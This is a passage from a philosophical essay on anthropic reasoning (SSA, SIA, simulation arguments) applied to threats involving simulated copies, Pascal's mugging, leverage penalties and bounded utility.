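| 1,000 | 0.83 | −82 |
| 8 billion | 0.909 | −90 |

With nine outsiders in the reference class, he is almost exactly at the break-even point, and with ten he surrenders. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, found the same effect in the Sleeping Beauty problem. SSA gives the well-known answer of 1/2 for heads only if the reference class is narrow. If the class includes every waking by every human being, the answer is very close to 1/3, as it is under SIA.

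The effect depends on the number of outsiders being the same whether the threat is real or a bluff. Suppose that the stranger, if not bluffing, has placed each copy in a full simulation of the Earth with eight billion other conscious people. A real threat then multiplies both the readers of the message and the whole reference class by a thousand. The fraction *n*/*r* is the same as under a bluff, and *C* falls back to 0.00999. So a threatener who wants to persuade a follower of SSA with a wide reference class does better to simulate the copies without other conscious people. A follower of SIA ignores the extra people, since none of them could be him.

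Bostrom, who defends SSA, compares choosing a class to choosing a prior, since reasonable people may differ on both. Neal answers that a prior expresses beliefs about the world, while the choice of a class expresses at most an ethical judgement about who counts. Neal seems right in this case. Whether Dr. Evil classes himself as a reader of the message or as a human being does not affect what the stranger has built, yet it changes his credence from 1 per cent to 91.

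### Two rules without a reference class

*Sleeping Beauty and the Dynamics of De Se Beliefs* (Meacham 2008) defends compartmentalized conditionalization, a rule that keeps the low answer without requiring a choice of reference class. The rule first eliminates every possible world in which nobody has your evidence and keeps the remaining worlds in their prior proportions. It then divides each world's credence among the people in it who have your evidence. The number of such people affects only the second step, so the probability that the threat is real stays at 1 per cent, *C* is 0.00999, and Dr. Evil refuses.

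Meacham favours the rule partly because it respects the continuity of our beliefs over time. Dr. Evil thought last night that there was a 1 per cent chance of copies by morning, and he still thinks so in the morning. Sleeping Beauty stays at 1/2 when she wakes and when she learns that it is Monday. Meacham concedes that the rule also has counterintuitive consequences, but considers them less bad than those of Elga's answer.

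One of these consequences seems hard to accept. In a case from Carlsmith, God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people however it lands. On heads, one gets a red jacket and nine get blue ones. On tails, all ten get red ones. If you find that your jacket is red, your credence in heads should fall to 1/11, because a red jacket was ten times more likely on tails. SIA gives that answer, and so does SSA with all ten people in the reference class. But if the people in red are exact copies of one another, compartmentalized conditionalization leaves your credence in heads at 1/2, because someone sees a red jacket either way. SSA gives the same wrong answer if its reference class contains only people with exactly your evidence. The problem also affects science. In a universe so large that every possible observation is made by someone, including all the mistaken ones, a person who follows compartmentalized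 conditionalization could never count an observation for or against a theory.

Neal's own proposal, full non-indexical conditioning, also uses no reference class. Under it, you condition on the fact that someone has all your memories and perceptions, down to the most trivial detail, but not on the fact that this someone is you. For Dr. Evil, the result depends on how the copies differ.

Let *e* be the chance that any given reader has exactly Dr. Evil's present experience, including his heart rate and the path of a fly on the wall. If the copies reproduce the original perfectly, the chance that someone has this experience is *e* whether or not the copies exist. So the prior stays at 1 per cent, and an even split among the readers again gives a *C* of 0.00999.

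If the details vary at random from one reader to the next, without revealing who is the original, a real threat provides a thousand independent chances for this experience to occur. The probability that someone has it is 1 − (1 − *e*)^(*N* + 1), which is close to (*N* + 1)*e* when *e* is very small. Under a bluff, the probability is *e*. The experience is therefore nearly a thousand times as likely under a real threat, which raises *C* to 0.909, as under SIA.

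A little variety is enough to change his decision. If the details leave only ten equally likely versions of the experience, *C* is 0.092, slightly above the break-even point. With a thousand versions, it is 0.86.

So someone following this rule would refuse if the fly took the same path in every room and surrender if it wandered freely. Neal avoids this difficulty by excluding cases with exact duplicates, and argues that identical wakings for Sleeping Beauty may be impossible even in principle. That is reasonable for a human but less so for software, since running the same program a thousand times on the same inputs produces a thousand identical runs. Carlsmith repeats a complaint by Frank Arntzenius and Cian Dorr that excluding such cases is unjustified.

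### Why the number of copies might count

A rule is no more likely to be true because it lets Dr. Evil refuse. Some cases that involve neither threats nor copies support SIA.

Neal describes a sailor who visits two ports and has a woman in each who wants a child by him. He tosses a fair coin to decide whether to have a child with both women (tails) or only with the one whose city comes first in a guidebook he hasn't read (heads). You are his child, and you know all this except which city comes first and whether you have a half-sibling. On heads there was a 1/2 chance that he would choose your mother, and on tails he was certain to have a child with her, so your credence in heads should be 1/3. Your mother, who has no doubt about who she is, would reason the same way. Neal thinks Sleeping Beauty's two wakings are like the two possible children, but more similar to each other.

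He also tests rules by giving the puzzled person a companion. His example is a prince who wakes beside Beauty on some days and alone on others, but the test works for Dr. Evil too. Imagine a thousand identical rooms, with a guard in each who doesn't know which room he is in. If the threat is real, every room contains a Dr. Evil. If it is a bluff, only one does. A guard who finds a Dr. Evil in his room has seen something that was certain on a real threat and had a chance of 1 in 1,000 on a bluff. By ordinary probability, his credence that the threat is real should be

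0.01/(0.01 + 0.99/1,000) = 0.91.

The guard and Dr. Evil can tell each other everything they know, so it is hard to see how Dr. Evil could keep his estimate at 1 per cent while agreeing that the guard's estimate of 91 per cent is right. A follower of SSA can restore agreement by including the guards in the reference class, but then both estimates become about 83 per cent, and that figure depends on the number of guards. The follower of SSA could also reply that if there is no guard, Dr. Evil has nobody to disagree with. This justifies leaving guards out of the reference class only if the presence of a silent bystander changes what Dr. Evil should believe about the stranger.

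Carlsmith adapts another argument from Stuart Armstrong. God creates ten people in the dark, one in a red jacket and nine in blue, and tosses a fair coin. An hour later he kills those in blue if it landed heads, and the one in red if it landed tails. A survivor should be 10 per cent confident that his jacket is red, and SSA and SIA both give this answer if the reference class includes all ten. Now suppose God tosses the coin first and creates only those he would have spared, one person in red on heads or nine in blue on tails. SIA still gives 10 per cent, while SSA gives 50. But it is not clear why a person's confidence should depend on whether the others died or never existed.

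### The presumptuous philosopher

The best-known objection to SIA comes from Bostrom. In his thought experiment, physicists have two theories of the universe that fit the evidence equally well. One implies a trillion observers, and the other a trillion trillion. The physicists plan a cheap experiment to decide between them, but a philosopher who accepts SIA tells them not to bother, because the second theory is a trillion times likelier. Even if the experiment favours the first theory by a thousand to one, she still thinks the second is likelier. Most people find this absurd. Under SIA, Dr. Evil's rise from 1 per cent to 91 comes from the same inference on a smaller scale.

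Carlsmith agrees that the result is very bad but thinks we should consider accepting it, partly because SSA leads to similar overconfidence. Suppose you think there is a 10 per cent chance that humanity will die out after 200 billion people have lived, and a 90 per cent chance that it will last until 200 trillion have. If the reference class is all humans, you are a thousand times more likely to be among the first 200 billion if humanity dies out early. SSA therefore raises the chance of early extinction from 10 per cent to 99. This is the Doomsday Argument, which also reaches a confident conclusion about the world without any new observation of it. Under SIA the chance stays at 10 per cent, because the later people are not people you could be.

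Neal thinks the philosopher is right if the theories disagree about how densely observers fill a universe of a given size, but that the example doesn't clearly show anything if they disagree about the size of the universe itself. The stranger's threat looks more like a dispute about density, since the question is whether a world of a given size contains more readers. Someone persuaded by Neal could therefore distrust SIA in cosmology and still apply it to the message, at least when the copies differ in their details.

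Another objection is that SIA makes Dr. Evil change his mind for no apparent reason. Suppose he knows tonight that there is a 1 per cent chance that the stranger will copy him in his sleep. He also knows that in the morning he will be 91 per cent confident that it happened. This seems to violate Reflection, the principle that your present credence should match the one you expect to have later. *Bayesian Beauty* notes that people who answer 1/3 in the Sleeping Beauty problem appear to violate both Reflection and the standard rule for updating on evidence. It also notes that they cannot be offered a series of bets over time that guarantees them a loss, as people who violate these principles usually can. Betting arguments are hard to interpret here anyway, because the right stake depends on one's decision rule, and evidential decision theory combined with SIA can count the copies twice.

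Carlsmith replies that the person who wakes has learned something. He should think of himself as one particular observer at one particular moment, who might not have existed and was more likely to exist if there were many observers. This makes sense of the change, but only for someone willing to treat his own existence as evidence. Dr. Evil can fairly answer that he was going to read the message regardless, but he no longer knows that he is the man who was going to do so.

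SSA has odder results when the copies lie in the future. Suppose Dr. Evil learns for certain that he is the original, and that a fair coin tossed tomorrow will decide whether the stranger makes 999 copies. If the reference class includes these possible copies, then under SSA he is a thousand times more likely to be the original if the copies are never made. SSA therefore gives a 1 in 1,001 chance that the coin will land on the side that produces copies, while SIA gives 1/2.

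Carlsmith gives an example in which this reasoning amounts to a kind of telekinesis. A boulder is rolling towards a puppy, and you, wearing a red jacket, resolve to create a trillion people in blue jackets unless it swerves. If those people are in your reference class, SSA implies that you should expect the boulder to swerve, since otherwise your red jacket would make you an improbably rare kind of observer. A follower of SSA can avoid such results by excluding the future people, but must then explain why they don't belong in the class. Carlsmith considers these results worse than the presumptuous philosopher case, and they do seem worse, since few beliefs are better founded than the belief that a fair coin is equally likely to land heads or tails.

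SIA has trouble with infinite universes. If someone gives any chance to a universe with infinitely many people in his situation, SIA requires him to be certain that he lives in such a universe, but gives him no way to work out which one is likelier. Carlsmith prefers SIA to SSA but wants a better theory than either, and he doubts that any theory could keep SIA's attractive results while avoiding the presumptuous philosopher problem.

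Dr. Evil may well be unsure which rule is right. He could average the two answers, weighted by his confidence in each rule, though this may be too simple. If he divides his confidence between SIA and SSA with the narrow class, a 9 per cent credence in SIA is enough to raise *C* to 1/11. To refuse on these grounds, he must be more than 90 per cent sure that SIA is wrong.

### If nobody has mentioned any copies

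Bostrom's simulation argument seems to extend Dr. Evil's problem to everyone. It uses a broader principle of indifference than Elga's. If some fraction of all people with experiences broadly like ours live in simulations, and nothing about your own experiences indicates whether you are simulated, your credence that you are should equal that fraction.

Carlsmith has two doubts about Bostrom's reasoning. First, Bostrom relies on estimates of computing power, such as 10^42 operations per second for a computer with the mass of a planet, while simulating human history would take at most about 10^36 operations in total. The total is that low only because the simulators would leave out most of the universe, including detailed stars. But our evidence that the stars are real is at least as good as our evidence about planet-sized computers, so Carlsmith asks why we should trust only the evidence about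 computers. Second, if we are in a simulation, what we have learned about computers may be true only inside it, so it may be poor evidence of what the simulators can do.

Carlsmith thinks that a more modest argument holds despite both doubts. You can't be confident both that simulated people like you vastly outnumber the rest and that you are not simulated. If you give a 20 per cent chance to a world in which they outnumber the others by 999,999 to 1, your credence that you live in that world and are not simulated can be at most one in five million. You can satisfy this constraint either by raising your credence that you are simulated or by lowering the 20 per cent, and the argument gives no reason to prefer one over the other. It also gives no reason to prefer SSA or SIA in Dr. Evil's case. Under both rules, Dr. Evil is 999 times as confident of being a copy as of being the original in a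 world with copies. The rules differ over how likely the bluff is, which Carlsmith's constraint doesn't settle.

The argument therefore supplies no particular value of *p* for someone who has received no message. A simulated person is also not necessarily a copy of the kind the threat requires. Even a detailed simulation of the past would presumably not reproduce anyone's experience exactly, and Carlsmith sees no obvious reason to take seriously the idea that many people are having exactly your experience. The simulators would also have to be ready to punish the particular act you are considering. You could therefore have a 20 per cent credence that you live in a simulation but a minute credence that you are a copy who will be tortured for refusing to surrender.

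*The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* gives a reason to think that simulations with conscious inhabitants are rare. Those inhabitants might build simulations of their own, and so on, until the demand exceeded the computing power available in base reality or someone at a lower level shut down all the simulations above them. A civilisation that can't rule out being simulated would therefore endanger itself by running such simulations. If advanced civilisations are prudent enough to avoid this risk, the background chance of being simulated is low. The argument has less bearing on a single determined threatener, who may think the risk worth taking.

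Specific evidence can make the possibility of being simulated much harder to dismiss. Carlsmith imagines a scientist who has built a scanner that can create a billion simulated people with exactly the experiences of whoever stands in a certain white room. She is standing in the room, about to press the button that creates them, and knows that each of them will seem to be doing the same. Carlsmith says that in her place he could not comfortably believe he was the real scientist, and that he would feel the same if the scanner got the random specks of light in his visual field wrong. Even if she were going to press the button only if a ten-sided die landed on a particular number, he thinks she could not give that outcome a 10 per cent chance and remain practically certain she was not simulated.

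## Threats that name enormous numbers of copies

The stranger who claims to have made 999 copies of Dr. Evil could just as easily have claimed a billion. How much the larger number helps a bluffer depends on how Dr. Evil counts the copies when judging whether he is one, and on how much the number lowers his prior *p* that they exist.

Naming an enormous number of copies strengthens the threat very little if Dr. Evil uses the self-sampling assumption (SSA) with a reference class of only himself and his copies. If *p* is his prior probability that the threat is real and *N* is the number of copies, his credence *C* that he is a copy is *pN*/(*N* + 1), which never exceeds *p*. If the class also includes *M* outsiders, naming more copies can raise the odds that the threat is real by a factor of at most *M* + 1. With eight billion outsiders and a *p* of one in a trillion, *C* stays below 0.008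 however many copies the stranger names, so Dr. Evil refuses.

The self-indication assumption (SIA) sets no such ceiling. Under SIA, Dr. Evil's credence *C* that he is a copy is *pN*/(1 + *pN*), and he should surrender once *pN* exceeds 0.1. If he gives a threat of 1,000 copies a prior of 1 in 20,000, *pN* is 0.05 and he refuses. The table shows how *C* changes as the threat names more copies.

| How *p* changes as *N* grows | 1,000 copies | 1 million | 1 billion |
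|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1 in 20,000 | 0.048 | 0.98 | 0.99998 |
| Falls as 1/√*N* | 0.048 | 0.61 | 0.98 |
| Falls as 1/*N* | 0.048 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| Falls as 1/*N*² | 0.048 | 0.00005 | 0.00000005 |

So *C* tends to 1 as *N* grows, unless *p* falls at least as fast as 1/*N*. If *p* falls exactly that fast, *C* stays constant, and this protects him only if he would have refused the smaller threat. For example, if *p* started at 1 per cent for a thousand copies, *pN* would stay at 10 and *C* at 0.91 however large *N* became.

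Rejecting SIA does not remove the problem for a man who cares about every copy as much as himself and takes his own refusal as evidence that they all refuse. For him, refusing is worth 10 − 100*pN*, so he too should surrender once *pN* exceeds 0.1.

### Pascal's mugging

Philosophers call the general problem of tiny probabilities and vast stakes Pascal's mugging. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal's Mugging*, imagines a man who demands five dollars and threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people unless he gets it. The carets stand for repeated exponentiation, so 3^^3 is 3^27, or about 7.6 trillion, and 3^^^3 is a tower of threes with that many levels. The number in the threat, 3^^^^3, is far larger still.

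Refusing saves five dollars but loses *pN* lives in expectation, so it is justified in expectation only if *p* is extremely small. Solomonoff induction, a formal way of setting priors, halves a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit in the program needed to specify it. This penalises complicated hypotheses but not ones that involve huge numbers, because a short program can compute 3^^^^3. Yudkowsky points out that a number of that size would still be enormous after being multiplied by a probability with as many zeros after the decimal point as the Bible has letters. He would not pay, but he could not name the principle that justified refusing, and he worried that an AI built to follow the formal rule would pay.

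Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, tells the story with smaller numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal to hand over his wallet in return for a larger sum tomorrow. Pascal sees perhaps one chance in 1,000 that the man would bring back ten times the 10 livres in it, but far less chance that he would bring back 2,000 times as much. The mugger then claims to come from the Seventh Dimension and to be able to grant any finite amount of happiness. Pascal gives one chance in 10 quadrillion that the man has this power and will keep any promise he makes, however extravagant. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, and the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion of them:

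10^18 × 10^−16 − 1 = 99 days.

Pascal finds no flaw in the sum and hands over his wallet.

Pascal might have done better to question the single probability he gave for all promises. Earlier, he had trusted the mugger less as the promised sum rose, and Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, observes that the mugger never objected to this. If Pascal had continued this way, he would have needed a lower probability for each larger offer.

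Yudkowsky (2013), in *Pascal's Muggle*, thinks Bostrom's numbers are too small to show the real difficulty, since he would readily give less than one chance in 10^18 that a random person has such powers. A hypothesis that takes 332 bits to specify has a prior of about 10^−100, which offsets a promise to save 10^100 lives. But a promise to save 10^(10^100) lives takes hardly any longer to write, and the hypothesis would have to take about 10^100 bits to specify for its prior to offset that promise. The same problem arises without a mugger when an agent adds up the value of an act over all hypotheses, because the unlikely ones contribute more and more and the sum does not converge.

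Naming a larger number raises Pascal's stakes while his probability stays tiny. A selfish Dr. Evil never has more than 100 at stake, because he can suffer only one man's torture, but under SIA a larger number raises his credence that he will suffer it. To persuade a follower of SSA with the narrow reference class, the stranger still has to threaten a worse torture.

### Hanson's reply and the leverage penalty

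The economist Robin Hanson responded to the original post by questioning the mugger's control over his victims. Vast numbers of people may suffer somewhere, he argued, but their fate is unlikely to depend on what one person does. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism* (2016) describes this as the most popular solution in the discussion that followed.

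*Pascal's Muggle* turns the idea into a counting argument. Suppose that each person's fate depends on at most ten occasions, and that at most ten people decide what happens on each. Then at most 100 people have a decisive say in any one person's fate, so the average person has a decisive say in at most 100 fates. At most a fraction 100/*N* of people can therefore each have a decisive say in *N* fates. Before you consider your own circumstances, the probability you assign to being one of them should be no higher than that. Yudkowsky calls this a leverage penalty. Ignoring the constant, the prior is 1/*N*, so multiplying it by *N* lives gives the same expected value whether the mugger names a thousand victims or 3^^^^3.

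The penalty is not enough without the older one for complexity. If the probability is exactly 1/*N*, a promise to save *N* lives for five dollars is worth one life in expectation, which is still a bargain. The expected values of infinitely many such promises, one for each *N*, also add up to infinity.

A prior this low is also a problem, because no one could gather enough evidence to overcome it. A century of sensory experience could supply evidence no stronger than about 10^(10^26) to 1, far too weak for a prior of one in 10^(10^100). In Yudkowsky's story, the victim remains unconvinced even when the mugger tears open the sky to prove his powers. The victim would also have to reject a simple, well-tested theory of physics if it implied that our descendants could create 10^(10^100) people, because too many lives would then depend on us.

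Claims on the scale of the visible universe don't cause this problem. If the hundred billion humans who have ever lived determine the fate of 10^80 centuries of life, the prior probability of being one of them is around 10^−68. About 226 bits of evidence are enough to overcome that prior, and a person can get that much by looking around the room.

A victim who disbelieves the mugger may still pay. If the torn sky is a billion times more likely when the mugger is honest, seeing it raises the probability of honesty from 1/*N* to a billion in *N*, and paying the five dollars saves a billion lives in expectation. The victim therefore pays despite being almost certain that the money is wasted. Yudkowsky finds this reasoning suspiciously clever. If he saw a real hole in the sky, he would conclude that he had set his prior wrongly, and he accepts that this makes him logically incoherent.

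### Why the penalty does not protect Dr. Evil

The leverage penalty is SSA applied to a population of victims. In a world with one decider and *N* victims, a randomly chosen person has a 1/(*N* + 1) chance of being the decider. SIA cancels this penalty because it first multiplies the world's weight by *N* + 1, the number of people in it.

Suppose the stranger's 999 simulated people are ordinary victims who receive no message, and the reader is otherwise alone in the world. If the reference class includes the victims, SSA lowers a 1 per cent prior that the threat is real to about 1 in 100,000, so the expected loss from refusing is about a hundredth of a life. SIA leaves the prior at 1 per cent, so the expected loss is about ten lives.

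The penalty does not arise in a simulation-based threat, because Hanson's argument restricts only how many people can control a great many fates. The stranger is describing a thousand copies who all read the message, and each copy's choice determines only whether that copy suffers.

| If the threat is real | SSA multiplies its prior weight by | SIA multiplies its prior weight by |
|---|---|---|
| One reader decides for *N* others | 1/(*N* + 1) | 1 |
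| *N* + 1 readers each decide for themselves | 1 | *N* + 1 |

The SSA column assumes that the reference class contains only the person being threatened and the *N* copies. The SIA values are *N* + 1 times as large as the SSA values in both rows, and the leverage penalty applies to the top row.

The Center on Long-Term Risk reaches a penalty of about 1/*N* with a different argument, which might seem more promising because it involves exact copies of the decider. A universe large enough to hold *N* victims can also hold very many copies of you who face pranks, hallucinations and lying muggers. If the number of these fake muggings grows in proportion to *N*, while each genuine mugging has only one decider, the chance that yours is genuine is some constant divided by *N*.

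But when the threat is aimed at the copies themselves, the number of copies who face a genuine threat also grows in proportion to *N*. Suppose that for every copy of Dr. Evil who will really be tortured for refusing, there are fifty whose simulators have no intention of punishing anyone. A copy who refuses then has a 1 in 51 chance of torture, whether there are thousands of copies or trillions, and his expected loss falls from 100 to about 2. He could still refuse if he were fairly confident of being the original. But under SIA with a large *N*, he is nearly certain to be a copy, so his plan is worth almost nothing to him and even a loss of 2 makes him surrender.

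### Bounding utility

If the prior does not make such threats improbable enough to ignore, one might limit how much any outcome can matter. If Pascal counts no reward as worth more than a trillion happy days, he values the mugger's offer at no more than a ten-thousandth of a day and keeps his wallet. Another reason to want such a bound is that, as Vann McGee proved, someone with unbounded utilities who recognises infinitely many possible states of the world will accept a set of bets that together guarantee a loss.

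The bound also leads people to reject some attractive gambles. Suppose someone values saving *n* billion lives at *n*/(1 + *n*/10), which approaches but never reaches 10. Saving 100 billion lives is then worth 9.09, and saving a trillion is worth 9.90. This person would choose a certain rescue of 100 billion over a 90 per cent chance of rescuing a trillion, although the gamble saves nine times as many people in expectation.

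It is also hard to say what the bound should apply to. If it limits the total value of the world, then the value of a rescue depends on how many happy people already live in distant galaxies. If it limits the value of each choice separately, then ten rescues of 10 billion people each are worth 5 each, or 50 in total, while a single rescue of the same 100 billion people is worth 9.09.

None of this helps a selfish Dr. Evil who accepts SIA, because his stakes were already bounded. As *C* approaches 1, the expected value of refusing approaches −100. If he cared a hundred times less about torture, it would approach −1, and he would still surrender. A bound does help a follower of SSA with the narrow class and a *p* of 1 per cent, who can keep refusing indefinitely if he regards no torture as worse than −900. It can also help someone who cares about all the copies, particularly if he counts any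 number of identical lives as one.

### Ignoring very small probabilities

In 1714 Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed treating very improbable cases as impossible, a policy the philosopher Bradley Monton has named Nicolausian discounting. With a cut-off of one in a million, Pascal dismisses the mugger. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* suggests a principled basis for a cut-off, namely that some probabilities are so small that they violate an implicit assumption behind expected utility theory, but acknowledges that its placement remains somewhat arbitrary.

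Any cut-off strict enough to be useful would also rule out many sensible precautions. Suppose a seat belt has a one in 10 million chance of saving your life on a given trip. Someone who ignored chances below one in a million would never fasten it, although over 40,000 trips the chance adds up to 1 in 250. Whether a risk falls below the cut-off also depends on how finely we divide the outcomes. If we divide a 1 per cent chance of a flood among a million equally likely water levels, each level has a chance of only one in 100 million.

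Carlsmith (2022) argues in *On expected utility* that small probabilities can be broken down into larger conditional probabilities. Suppose a disaster happens only if two independent events occur, each with a chance of 1 in 10,000. Someone who ignores the combined chance of 1 in 100 million won't pay a penny for protection today. He will pay a great deal for it if the first event occurs, and he could have foreseen this.

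A cut-off also has to work against muggers who don't claim magical powers. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger wants a pint of beer and appeals to the tiny but realistic chance that an everyday act will affect humanity's long-term future. A cut-off rules out his argument, but it also rules out many reasons for voting in a national election or joining a large research effort, where one person's contribution is very unlikely to decide the result.

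Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown that drawbacks of this kind are hard to avoid. Someone could start with a guaranteed reward and repeatedly accept a 1 per cent cut in its probability in exchange for a reward many times larger. Each trade looks good, but after about 3,700 of them the probability is below Pascal's one in 10 quadrillion. Anyone who refuses to end up with that gamble must turn down one of the trades, as people with bounded utilities or a cut-off do, or prefer each gamble to the one before it without preferring the last to the first.

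Dr. Evil's choice depends on when he applies the cut-off. Let *p* be one in a billion and *N* be 10^18. If he discards *p* before applying SIA, he refuses. But someone who discarded improbable hypotheses before looking at the evidence could never learn how forty coin tosses came out, because each sequence has a prior probability of about one in a trillion. If he applies SIA first, his credence that he is a copy is nearly 1 and his credence that he is the original is one in a billion. He must then ignore the possibility that he is the original, which was his last reason to refuse.

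### Priors that penalise large claims

The remaining option is to assign a lower prior probability to threats that name more copies. Yudkowsky considered penalising hypotheses that require a lot of computation, but called it a hack. Under that penalty, a person would have grounds to think the galaxies are lights on a painted backdrop, because a backdrop takes less computation than real stars.

The laws of probability do not by themselves require a penalty large enough to limit *pN*. The chances of all the possible numbers of copies must add up to 1, so large numbers cannot all be likely, but a few easily named ones can keep most of the probability. For example, someone could give a half to 10 copies, a quarter to 10^10, an eighth to 10^(10^10), and so on. These chances add up to 1, yet *pN* grows without limit.

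A follower of SIA also cannot simply divide every prior by the number of people who could be him. Suppose a machine will make a billion copies of him if a fair coin lands tails. Under this rule, he would start out treating tails as a billion times less likely than heads. Applying SIA would then multiply the weight of tails by a billion and return its probability to one half, the same probability that a follower of SSA with the narrow class started with. He would still be using SIA in name, but he would lose the verdicts that made it attractive, such as the answer of 1/3 for the sailor's child.

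*Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022) continues Bostrom's dialogue by having a friend advise Pascal to allow for mistakes about his own expected utilities. This is good advice for someone whose calculation favors giving away his wallet, but it helps Dr. Evil less. His most likely mistake is choosing the wrong rule for counting copies, and if *N* is large, even a modest credence in SIA would make him surrender.

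### When a bigger claim deserves less belief

A penalty is easier to defend when it is based on what would have to be true of the world for the larger claim to hold. Dr. Evil can test a penalty by imagining the same message with ten times as many copies and asking how much less likely it is to be true. Under SIA, the threatener gains from naming the larger number unless it makes the message at least ten times less likely to be true.

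Some features of a threat should make *p* shrink:

- **The copies need resources.** Replicas like Dup need a laboratory each, so a thousand are much harder to make than one. With software the decline should come in steps. On the estimates in Bostrom's simulation argument, a planet-sized computer could run about 10^17 human lives a second. Anyone who owned one could make a million copies as easily as a thousand, but a claim of 10^40 would call for something else entirely.
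- **Liars can name any number.** An honest threatener can name only as many copies as he has made, while a bluffer will pick whatever number frightens people most. A suspiciously convenient number is therefore evidence of a bluff.
- **One reader supposedly controls everyone's fate.** Here the leverage penalty applies, at least for those who reject SIA.

Other features should not make a threat less credible. Its horror is no evidence against it, unless a more horrible threat would take more effort or resources to carry out. A trillion copies are hard to picture, but that doesn't make them harder to create. It is also no reason for doubt that all the copies face the same choice. And if the threatener has a machine that demonstrably works, as Carlsmith's scientist does in the white room, going from a thousand copies to a billion may only require changing a setting.

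Suspecting a bluff can lower *p* a long way, but not always enough to justify refusing. Suppose one sender in 100 has really made copies, and one in a million of those has made a trillion, while one bluffer in ten would claim a trillion. A message that names a trillion copies then has about one chance in 10 million of being true. That is 100,000 times less than the 1 per cent Dr. Evil began with, but *pN* is still about 100,000, which is a million times the level at which a follower of SIA should surrender. A firm limit on resources would cap the number of copies the stranger could credibly name, but if the limit were 10^17, Dr. Evil could refuse the largest credible threat only if *p* were below 10^−18.

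## Weighing each possible situation by what the choice can change

Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), a stranger who names enough copies can make Dr. Evil almost certain that he is one of them. In the cases so far, that was enough to make him surrender, because a copy has more to lose by refusing than the original has to gain. But the original might have far more at stake. Suppose the original gains *G* by refusing, each of *N* copies loses *H*, and Dr. Evil thinks he is equally likely to be any of these *N* + 1 people. The expected value of refusing is then (*G* − *NH*)/(*N* + 1), so he should refuse whenever *G* is greater than *NH*, however small his credence that he is the original.

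Brian Tomasik of the Center on Long-Term Risk quotes a version of this idea from Michael Vassar. If you think you are Napoleon, and everyone who thinks so is in a mental institution, you should still act like Napoleon, because your actions matter a lot if you are right. The advice assumes that the patients lose little by following it. It is bad advice if enough patients each give up a chance of release.

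### Betting as if the world were real

The fullest statement of the argument is David Matolcsi's *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024). Matolcsi thinks he was probably in a simulation while writing it. Advanced civilisations might want to know how people at a turning point in history think about simulations, and simulating one person at a desk takes much less computing power than simulating a whole Earth. Suppose that simulators spend equal computing power on whole Earths and on single people. If people think about simulations in one moment in a million on a whole Earth and one in a hundred in the small simulations, someone thinking about them is 10,000 times as likely to be in a small simulation as in a simulation of a whole Earth. Matolcsi puts the chance of being in a small simulation below a half for a person relaxing on a beach.

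He expects most of these simulations to end soon after the person stops thinking about the subject, and he thinks there is a decent chance that a message of thanks will appear in the sky first. Yet he would turn down a friend's offer to let him bet $100 that the message will appear. If he won, he would be about to disappear and could not spend the money. In a simulation of the whole Earth, he could use it to help people whose suffering is real, and in base reality he could use it to reduce the risk of human extinction, which would affect a vast future. Even if he were 90 per cent sure of seeing the message, an even-money bet would offer him no winnings he could use and a 10 per cent chance of losing $100 that he could have put to good use. So he bets, and makes every other decision, almost as if he were certain that he is in base reality.

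This example suits the argument unusually well because he would win the money only where it was useless. Torture is different because, if Dr. Evil is Dup, the pain will be as bad in the laboratory as it would be on the moon. He can't discount it just because nothing in a laboratory has wider effects.

Matolcsi's *Probabilities are not the right concept* (2026) illustrates the general point with money. Someone may prefer a dollar if there is no hyperinflation to ten dollars if there is, yet still think hyperinflation quite likely, because ten dollars would then buy very little. To infer a probability from a bet, we need a prize worth the same in every case. Matolcsi tries using a happy planet that appears far away, unaffected by anything on Earth, as the prize. This works for bets on rain or hyperinflation, but not for bets on whether we are in a simulation, because we would have to say whether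 the planet appears inside or outside the simulation.

In the 2024 essay, Matolcsi goes further and says that only expected values are real. A reader objected that nobody can calculate an expected value without first giving each possible world some weight. That seems right, but Matolcsi's practical point still holds. Simulators can easily raise the chance that you are in a small simulation by running more of them, so a forecasting machine that reported only probabilities would be easy to sway. Running more simulations sways someone much less if they also consider how much depends on their choice in each possible situation.

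### What simulators would have to pay

Suppose a million copies exist alongside one original. If the reader is the original, defying the simulators is better by a billion units, because the original controls that much of the future. If the reader is a copy, complying is better by 1 unit, because a copy controls only the small world the simulators have given it. Now suppose the simulators also promise each copy that complies another 10,000 units outside the simulation.

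| | Number of people | Units at stake for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original | 1 | 1,000,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 |
| Copies without the payment | 1,000,000 | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| Copies with the payment | 1,000,000 | 10,001 | 10,001,000,000 |

Without the payment, the case where the reader is the original outweighs the case where he is a copy by 1,000 to 1, so he should refuse, even though he is almost certainly a copy. With the payment, the case where he is a copy outweighs the other by 10 to 1, so he should comply.

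The break-even payment is 999 units per copy. Together with the 1 unit that each copy already had at stake, this totals a billion units across all the copies, exactly what the original would give up. Simulators who want to move such a person with rewards must therefore put up about as much as they are asking for, however many copies they divide it among. They can offer less if they ask for less. If the original had to give up only a thousandth of what he controls, the copies' stakes would balance his with no outside payment. The reader may also doubt the promise, and he should defy the simulators if he thinks the chance of payment is below about 10 per cent.

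Matolcsi accepts that such rewards could count for a lot, because simulators may rule universes so much larger than ours that 10 billion units is a trifling amount to them. He replies that base realities still matter more in total, because deciding well in the huge outer universe is even more important. This reply applies to the reader only if someone in the reader's exact state faced the same choice there. If the reader's only original lives in a small universe, the original's case is worth a billion units no matter how much the simulators own.

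A copy might have a great deal at stake even if no one makes it an offer. In *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, Wei Dai considers an assumption such as Max Tegmark's Mathematical Universe Hypothesis, under which every mathematical structure physically exists. Many simulations of our universe would then run in universes with far more computing power, and Dai thinks we could probably escape from some of them, for example by exploiting a software or hardware flaw.

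In a reply to a reader, Matolcsi calls an outside reward "a fair deal" that should influence the person who receives the offer. Threats can require far fewer resources. A reward of 10,000 units takes resources that the simulators could have used for something else, but torturing a million copies may take little more than running them in comfort. If the person threatened counts each torture as a loss of 100 units, the simulators have put 100 million units at stake with almost no extra resources.

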